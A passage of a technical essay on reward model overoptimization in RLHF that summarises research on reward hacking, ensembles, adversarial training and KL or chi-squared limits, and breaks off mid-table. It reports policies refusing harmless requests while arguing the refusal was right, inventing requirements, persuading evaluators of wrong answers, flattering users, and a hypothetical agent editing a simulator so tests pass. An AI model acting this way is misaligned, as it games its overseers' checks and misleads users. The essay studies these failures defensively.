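The fraction is the slope from regressing the gold reward on the proxy. Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, the covariance between gold and proxy is the gold reward's variance, $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and dividing it by the proxy's variance gives the slope. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A response that the proxy scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1.6 points above average in gold reward, and the other 0.4 is noise.

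Under the same assumptions, a reward model with slope $s$ ranks two random responses correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\sqrt{s})/\pi$. The table also gives the average gold reward of the response that best-of-16 picks, relative to the starting policy's average and in standard deviations of the gold reward.

| Noise variance | Gold gained per point of proxy | Accuracy on random pairs | Gold gain from best-of-16 |
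|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 66.7% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75.0% | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.75 | 83.3% | 1.53 |
| 1/4 | 0.80 | 85.2% | 1.58 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.77 |

If noise of this kind were the only problem, investing in more accurate reward models would predictably improve quality, and optimizing harder would never hurt, because the gold score would rise linearly with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scores fell, so there must have been other errors.

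"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the eventual fall in gold score mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between proxy and gold scores breaks down outside the range where the reward model learned it. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. The paper reports that optimized policies in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. It attributes the early gap between proxy and gold scores to noise. Both explanations are interpretations, since the experiment doesn't separate the errors by type.

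In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for this, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could do it. (The fourth version, causal Goodhart, covers features like length that go along with quality without producing it. In their setup it would look much like noise.)

### A flaw in one response out of 10,000

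A reward model can have a disastrous blind spot that barely affects its accuracy. Suppose the reward model in the table with 85.2% accuracy gives its highest scores to responses with a certain flaw. One in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses has this flaw, and flawed responses have a gold reward 3 points below average. (All these numbers are invented.) About one test pair in 5,000 contains a flawed response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. A benchmark the size of RewardBench 2 would probably contain at most one flawed response.

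Best-of-n picks a flawed response whenever at least one of its n samples has the flaw, which happens with probability $1-(1-0.0001)^n$.

| n | Chance of picking a flawed response | Average gold gain without the flaw | Average gold gain with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.90 | 2.34 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 3.44 | −0.63 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row, but the gain peaks at around 500 samples, and by 10,000 the selected responses are worse than the starting policy's average response.

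If a policy shows a flaw once in 10,000 responses, a policy that shows it in every response can be as little as $\log 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, of KL divergence away. Many of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs exceeded 15 nats, which is enough to make a flaw universal even if the starting policy shows it once in 3.3 million responses.

Exploitation can also appear suddenly as the KL penalty is reduced. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's responses are flawed, and that these score 5 points more than ordinary responses, which all score the same. In the exact solution of the penalized objective, flawed responses make up 1.5% of the policy's output at $\beta = 1$, 69% at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.25$. A developer who had seen good results at $\beta = 1$ could therefore ruin the policy by halving $\beta$.

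Real training can reinforce a flaw only after the policy happens to sample it, which can make exploitation look sudden. Under the training rule from Shang and colleagues' theory, the share $p$ of flawed responses grows at a rate of about $p^2\Delta$ while they are rare, where $\Delta$ is their advantage in score, so $1/p$ falls at a constant rate. If flawed responses start at 1 in 10,000, about 90% of the time they need to take over passes before they reach 1 in 1,000, and 99% before they reach 1 in 100. A team reading samples would therefore rarely see the flaw for almost the whole run. A real model may reach that point much sooner, because it can learn a flaw on one prompt and apply it to others.

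This doesn't prove that real reward models have such flaws, and Kwa and colleagues found none that mattered when they searched for them. The dangerous flaws are probably more ordinary, such as overrating padding or flattery, which policies already produce occasionally.

### What the theorems assume

The example also shows why low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the reward model overrates flawed responses by 8 points and makes no other errors, its average error is 0.0008 points on the starting policy's responses but 8 points on those of a policy that writes only flawed responses. In general, training can multiply the average error by up to the largest factor by which it raises any response's probability, which is 10,000 in this example.

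Theorems that promise a better outcome do so by restricting the errors. The guarantee that Kwa and colleagues proved for light-tailed errors requires them to be independent of quality, and a counterexample in the same paper shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that true quality follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model scores most responses perfectly, but for responses with quality between −1 and 1 it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model isn't biased towards anything. Yet a score of 6 almost always belongs to a middling response with a lucky error, because responses that deserve a 6 are far rarer. However high the developer sets the bar, the average quality of the responses that clear it never gets past about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1,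 because a response at the top of the middling range needs the least luck.)

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a reward must convey about people's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest proxy reward. The reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it.

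Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want, such as an untrained neural network, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the result when a capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. They have in mind situations in which $\bar V$ is close to zero and $V_0$ is well above it, because almost any drastic rearrangement of the world is bad. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, so the term includes milder outcomes than it usually does.

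Their first theorem says that a proxy $\hat r$ can avoid catastrophe only if its information about the true reward $r^*$, in bits, satisfies

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for the most attainable outcome succeeds, averaged over the environments it might face. Nobody knows beforehand which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify good ones for many contingencies, and a small $p$ makes this requirement large.

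For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the KL term is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits if $p$ is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. Each preference label carries at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least that many preference pairs. The 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 would exceed the first minimum but fall far short of the second.

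The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members share a reward, and $p$ becomes the chance of attaining a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their argument seems too pessimistic for broad groups. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of test logs, but a good chance of producing some sequence in which all the tests pass and nothing else has changed. If $p$ for the best group is 0.1, the minimum falls to 40 bits.

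The bound is also weak for a chatbot answering one fixed prompt. The policy can produce any response, so $p$ is 1 and the minimum is 4 bits. The minimum grows when the outcome depends on things the developer can't foresee, like the prompts users will send or the state of the systems an agent works on. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A developer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but can't list every such trick in advance.

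The third theorem, on weaker agents, shows that however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy beats $V_0$ at some strength of optimization, provided that the best uninformed policies aren't all equally good. The proof doesn't give a way to find that strength.

### Judges that agreed with the gold judge and still failed

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against reward models that write out their reasoning and against ones that don't, an experiment the DeepSeek, RM-R1 and J1 papers had left out. The reward models were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to reproduce the scores of a gold judge. That judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9.

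Some of these judges gave only a score. Others reasoned first, and most of those had been trained by distillation, in which they imitated the gold judge's reasoning, and then by reinforcement learning. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score their responses to 1,000 new prompts. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on held-out responses, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

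| Judge | Agreement | Policy's gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, score only, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement did not predict what happened to the policy. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was exploited, and two judges whose agreement differed by only 0.1 had opposite results. The policies learned to get nearly the top score from whichever judge they were trained against. Among judges that gave only a score, larger ones delayed the decline and produced a higher peak, as in the curves of Gao and colleagues, but none prevented the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

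The researchers repeated part of the experiment with judges that compare two responses, which provides a measure of the judges' ordinary accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of held-out pairs, but the policy trained against it still exploited it severely. The version with reasoning agreed on 94.8%, and the policy trained against it did very well according to the gold judge.

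The responses themselves undercut this apparent success for reasoning judges. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter distilled judge. The policy consistently declined harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, and added text arguing that declining was correct. The gold judge accepted the argument, even though its instructions already included rules against manipulation, which the researchers had written after seeing something similar in early tests. Adding rules against this specific trick did not help.

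The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a policy trained against the judge that compares responses scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Its responses contained made-up requirements that they then satisfied, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these for the user's own.

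Liu and colleagues correctly conclude that reasoning judges are much more effective as measured by the gold judge, but its scores had stopped reflecting anything a user would want. The distilled judges had learned the gold judge's way of reasoning and probably its blind spots as well, so a policy that exploited a distilled judge's errors also scored well with the gold judge. When the gold judge is a model, a rising gold score may therefore mean that the policy has improved or that it has found an error the two judges share.

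The gold score in these runs rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, roughly as predicted for a rare flaw that training reinforces. If that explanation is right, the policy only had to sample a response that slightly misled the judge, and GRPO then reinforced it. That would explain how a model with 8 billion parameters managed the adversarial kind of exploitation that Gao and colleagues expected only from stronger systems.

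The failure wasn't universal, as policies trained from the two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard-V2. The researchers attribute this to the difference in starting models. Judges stronger than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 might catch the trick, although these two were far more capable than the policy that fooled them.

Even a judge that is given the correct answer can fail this way. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on factual questions in which a judge model compares each response with a reference answer, and warns that weaker judges may mark very long wrong answers as correct, which then misleads the policy. Continuing to train the judge alongside the policy may delay this failure. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), doing so was one of two things that made the judge usable as the only source of reward.

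Well before these experiments, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that developers can't run RLHF for long because the model learns to game the reward model. In an August 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he wrote that RLHF rewards what looks good to people instead of what solves the problem. The objective in Go is to win, but he could not see an equivalent for a summary, a joke or a vague question about a software installation. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that in a later post he called the reward functions used in reinforcement learning "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game.

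If Karpathy is right, a better reward model mainly allows a longer run before exploitation sets in. The larger score-only judges in the Meta experiment did that, and their policies peaked higher, so money spent on a better reward model would not be wasted. But if he is right, the extra accuracy would not make a long run safe.

### Responses that mislead people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy that learns to exploit a reward model also becomes better at fooling the people who are supposed to notice when the reward model is wrong.

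The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

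After PPO, the researchers paid people to judge responses to 250 questions per task. Evaluators had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether a response came from the policy before or after PPO.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward model | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often evaluators approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
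| Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval of wrong responses | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was almost entirely undeserved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They reported that the trained policies invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments for false answers. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people check for, so some incorrect programs passed all of an evaluator's tests.

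Wen and colleagues present this as the unintended result of ordinary RLHF, but other researchers who later examined the published code dispute that description. In the question-answering task, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, so the policy usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models did not see the story at all. The trained policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. When a policy can't work out the answer and its reward model can't check it, the policy can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. In the programming task, the code also shortened about 30% of the problem descriptions.

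The critics reran the setting with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave the policy and the reward model the full story, used a newer language model that could fit it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they removed the full story and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original result may therefore come from the older model or the answer format.

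The original researchers replied that many developers truncate text to save compute, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to read long documents. Some real annotation work is like this, but the paper had not mentioned either restriction. The critics did not repeat the human study, the other question-answering setting or the programming task, so the programming result is less in doubt.

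The two sets of results support a narrower claim than the paper's title. When the reward model lacks the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, training can teach the policy to persuade people of wrong answers. The original figures are a poor guide to how often this happens when the reward model has that information. Better reward models can also fix the lack of information. In the rerun, giving the reward model the story was part of the change that produced 23 points of real accuracy.

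### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with a flawed reward. The update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28 (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

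OpenAI attributed part of the change to the reward. According to its explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI still considered the ratings informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

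Simple arithmetic shows how adding an informative signal can make a model worse. Suppose a developer gives the ratings a weight $w$ and the primary signal a weight $1-w$. The primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering response and users' ratings add 2. The combined reward for flattery is then

$$-(1-w) + 2w = 3w - 1$$

Flattery lowers the policy's reward by 0.1 points at $w = 0.3$ and raises it by 0.2 at $w = 0.4$. With enough optimization, the policy's behavior depends mostly on the sign of this effect, so a small change in the weights can turn a model that avoids flattery into one that flatters. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI may combine its signals quite differently.

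*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about flattery, and some of them felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users who get the new version with everyone else's.

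The episode supports the view that rewards matter a great deal, because changing the reward visibly changed a product within days of release. OpenAI drew a similar lesson, writing that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models. But the episode is limited evidence on whether the reward model matters more than the optimizer, because OpenAI's account does not quantify the effect of the new signal, and there was no second run with the same reward and gentler optimization.

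It is more useful as a warning about testing. The thumbs ratings used in training and the A/B tests used to approve the model both measured how users felt about a response soon after reading it. A model trained to please users in the moment will do well on a test of the same thing, and that test doesn't measure any harm this does. The testers who judged the model by a different standard were the ones who noticed that it seemed off.

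## Repairing the reward model compared with restraining the optimizer

People who think the reward model is the bottleneck can reasonably reply that a reward model is bad if it breaks down on unfamiliar responses, so exploitation shows that reward models need more work. But this reply can make their claim impossible to refute.

### A version that could be false

A perfect reward model gives every response the score it deserves, so no optimizer can exploit it. If quality includes robustness to any amount of optimization, every ruined policy counts as a reward model failure, even one ruined because an engineer forgot to turn on the KL penalty. The claim that reward model quality is the binding constraint then means only that maximizing a correct score gives a good result, which is true but doesn't help anyone decide how to spend a budget.

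Testing the claim requires a measure of robustness that a team can take before it trains the policy, such as the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses or the share of deliberate attacks that succeed. It also requires a comparison with the obvious alternative, which is to keep the faulty reward model and restrain the optimizer so that the policy doesn't move far enough to exploit it. The claim is then that money spent on a more robust reward model raises the best quality a policy can reach by more than the same money spent on better restraint. It would be false if a well-restrained policy trained on the old reward model turned out as good as one trained on the repaired model.

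Repairing the reward model can raise the peak of the quality curve, or it can delay the decline that follows without raising the peak. Only a higher peak supports the claim that reward model quality is the binding constraint, because a team can avoid the decline by stopping at the peak. A later decline still helps, because most teams can't measure true quality often enough to know when to stop.

### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

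The most direct repair is to label responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that collecting such labels repeatedly improves models significantly, and attributes the improvement to exploring new responses and easing the off-distribution problem. The labelled responses needn't come from exactly the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people loosely call preference data "on-policy" when it comes from the same family of models, and that such data is more robust than data from unrelated models.

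Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repairing the reward model in a controlled setting. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model on these preferences and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

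| What carries over | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Latest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward model | Latest proxy, the average or lowest score of all proxies so far, or one proxy with averaged parameters |
| Policy | Start again from the supervised model, continue from the last policy, or start from a blend |

Overoptimization shrank over the rounds, and pooling all the pairs gave much higher gold scores than the alternatives. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and every method still showed a little overoptimization after four. Gao and colleagues' untested formula predicts larger gains, with the peak growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

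Restarting each round from the supervised model was robust, though Wolf and colleagues say it limits how far the policy can go. Policies trained from the other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A corrected reward model can penalize a bad behavior, but a policy whose outputs have lost most of their variety may no longer produce anything better for training to reinforce.

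The benefit of pooling combines the effects of fresh data and more data. By the fourth round, a proxy trained on all the pairs has 4,000, while one trained on only the latest round has 1,000, which is below the threshold at which Gao and colleagues' proxies began to learn much. To isolate the effect of freshness, a researcher would have to train a second proxy on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy and see whether it did worse than the pooled one.

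### Combining several reward models

Reward models trained on the same pairs with different random seeds tend to agree about familiar responses and disagree about strange ones. An ensemble, a group of such models that score each response together, uses this disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores. The simplest is the average. The second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

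$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose that five reward models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another response 1.5. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so a policy trained on the average learns to write the response that one model overrates. The lowest scores are 1 and 1.5, and subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance from the average gives 0 and 1.5, so both of these rules favour the response that the models agree on.

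In the experiments, with a quarter of the training labels flipped, best-of-n still overoptimized against the average of the five reward models but not against either cautious rule. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. During PPO with reward models trained on the noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximized their average, and by about 20% when it maximized the average with a variance penalty.

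An ensemble helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and these five shared the same pretraining. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each version five times on preference data. That gave 25 reward models per task and size, differing only in their random seeds. The seeds also determined which pretraining text each version saw.

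The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Policy training increased these disagreements. Held-out accuracy therefore did little to predict how the reward models would behave once someone optimized against them.

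Combining scores also requires a change to the loss. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so one ensemble member could score every answer to a prompt 3 points below the others and always set the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of $r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)$, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero in every member.

They then built ensembles of five reward models and used a larger T5 reward model to judge the responses that each single model or ensemble picked from the policy's samples. On summaries, a single large reward model's picks beat the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time. Five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Under strong optimization with PPO, the judge's score fell for many single reward models and some ensembles with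 shared pretraining. It fell for ensembles with separate pretraining only when the members were the smallest size.

A second judge, not trained on the same preference data, detected more exploitation than the first. The researchers also examined the policies' outputs.

- In dialogue, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After PPO, about half of the policy's responses were lists, even with the full ensemble.
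- Summaries doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which avoids errors by saying less.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the habits could not be detected from disagreement among the members. The researchers note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate the same way.

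Adding members to an ensemble stops helping once nearly all the remaining exploits fool every member. Suppose that a share $s$ of possible exploits fools every reward model, and that each of the others fools any one model with probability $q$, independently. Taking the lowest of $k$ scores then leaves a share $s + (1-s)q^k$ of the exploits working. With $s = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$ (invented values), that share is 28% for one model, 10.7% for three and 10.03% for five, and it never falls below 10%. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four members and five. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that even ensembles of separately pretrained models don't eliminate reward hacking, and attributes this to shared failures.

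### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Developers can also search for exploits themselves and add them to the training data. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, at Nvidia and Georgia Tech, automated the search by training a policy to attack. The attacker looks for responses that the target reward model $R_1$ likes and a second reward model $R_2$ strongly dislikes:

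$$R_{\text{attack}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the starting policy's responses, and $C$ ensures that a response scoring below this threshold always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains far more by lowering the $R_2$ score than by raising the $R_1$ score further. The repair then has four steps.

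1. Train the attacker with RLOO on the usual prompts.
2. Keep the responses that $R_1$ scores above the threshold and on which the two models disagree far more than usual (at least 1.96 standard deviations).
3. Pair each with an ordinary response that $R_1$ scores above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

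No person labels the new pairs. The researchers justify this with a test against a gold reward model. On the attacker's responses, disagreement between the two reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality, so strong disagreement usually meant a bad response. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so they argue that penalizing disagreement throughout policy training, as the variance rule does, may mostly add noise.

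The attacks targeted three public reward models that led RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to a response that the judge considered worse. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model attacked | One exploit found | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
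|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that simply training a policy for three times as long as was useful produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. The low figure of 24% for Llama 405B may mean that gibberish fooled the judge too, though an attack counted only if the language models also preferred the same response in both orders. In any case, reward models at the top of an accuracy leaderboard had weaknesses that any competent reader would notice.

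After two rounds of repair, the attack no longer succeeded, at least for this attacker, but the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. A public benchmark would therefore not have captured most of the improvement. The attack's success rate showed it before anyone trained a policy, so the claim about robustness can be tested.

The effect on policies was mixed. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against the repaired reward model, with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, its peak gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. The main difference was that the score fell much less afterwards. With real preference data and language models as judges, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF, so a team able to stop at the peak would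 have used three times as much compute for a small gain.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has the same weakness as ensembles. If both reward models overrate a response, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it. Policies did best with around 1,000 added attack pairs and worse with more, perhaps because the attacker's responses are too alike.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model frozen and train a detector instead. One policy searches for exploits while the detector learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal states. During ordinary training, the detector then lowers the reward for responses that look like exploits. They report that a detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, so a developer may not have to foresee every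 exploit. Reward hacking also transferred between domains, as a policy trained to game coding rewards became more sycophantic without being rewarded for flattery.

### Stopping early and limiting distance

The easiest way to restrain the optimizer is to stop it before quality falls, either by ending training early or by strengthening the KL penalty. Someone has to choose the stopping point, and the best point for one skill may be too late for another, as it was for Ivison and colleagues' policies. Aouad and colleagues derive that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

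Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make the strongest case for restraint, arguing that the usual KL penalty limits the wrong thing. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the starting policy. They ask how far a policy can move before it is no longer guaranteed to improve.

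The answer takes a few lines. Rescale the true reward $X$ and the proxy $\tilde X$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting policy's responses, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. The proxy then equals $rX + E$, where the error $E$ averages 0 and has variance $1-r^2$. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of response $y$. The trained policy's average error is the starting policy's average of $wE$, which equals its average of $(w-1)E$ because $E$ averages 0. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the average of $(w-1)^2$ times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The average of $(w-1)^2$ is called the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence. If $G$ and $\tilde G$ are the gains in true and proxy reward, then

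$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Unlike the guarantee for light-tailed errors, this result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it uses a much stricter measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $w$, so it increases little when a few responses become enormously more likely. If the flaw that appears in 1 in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses rises to 10%, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.6 nats, compared with about 1.8 nats for harmless best-of-16 sampling. Measured by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, the flawed policy has moved 10 units and best-of-16 only 2.7.

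Laidlaw and colleagues also use a different distance for agents. A KL penalty compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in each action can add up and lead to very different situations. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy rewarded for saving money gave slightly less insulin at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore limit the difference between the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two distances are the same.

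They tested these limits in five environments where training on the proxy goes wrong. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed, and the unrestrained policy blocks a highway on-ramp so that the other cars can go faster. The table gives each method's true reward at the best penalty strength the researchers found for it. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

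| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, KL limit on actions | Proxy, $\chi^2$ limit on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
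| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | |

In traffic and glucose control, the $\chi^2$ limit captured about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward, without changing the proxy. In the pandemic simulator, it captured 11%, and the best of the other limits captured 21%. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. Keeping the policy close to its starting point avoids disaster there, but restraint gives up most of the possible gain when the proxy lacks something important.

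For the chatbot, training without a limit made the policy much worse than its starting point, while training with either limit made it slightly better. The two limits differed by 0.13, and the KL runs varied by 0.27 between seeds, so this result doesn't establish that $\chi^2$ is better for chatbots. The researchers didn't train the chatbot on the true reward, so the table doesn't show how much improvement the limits prevented. The true reward came from a larger reward model, which they had found could also be hacked with enough optimization. They chose the penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a real developer can't do.

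### How a better reward model permits a larger budget

The same inequality shows how repair and restraint interact. Suppose the proxy's scores are normally distributed over the starting policy's responses and a developer uses best-of-n. The proxy gain is the expected maximum of n normal draws, and $\chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. Setting the guaranteed gain to zero gives the lowest correlation at which best-of-n can't do harm, whatever form the errors take.

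| n | Proxy gain | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
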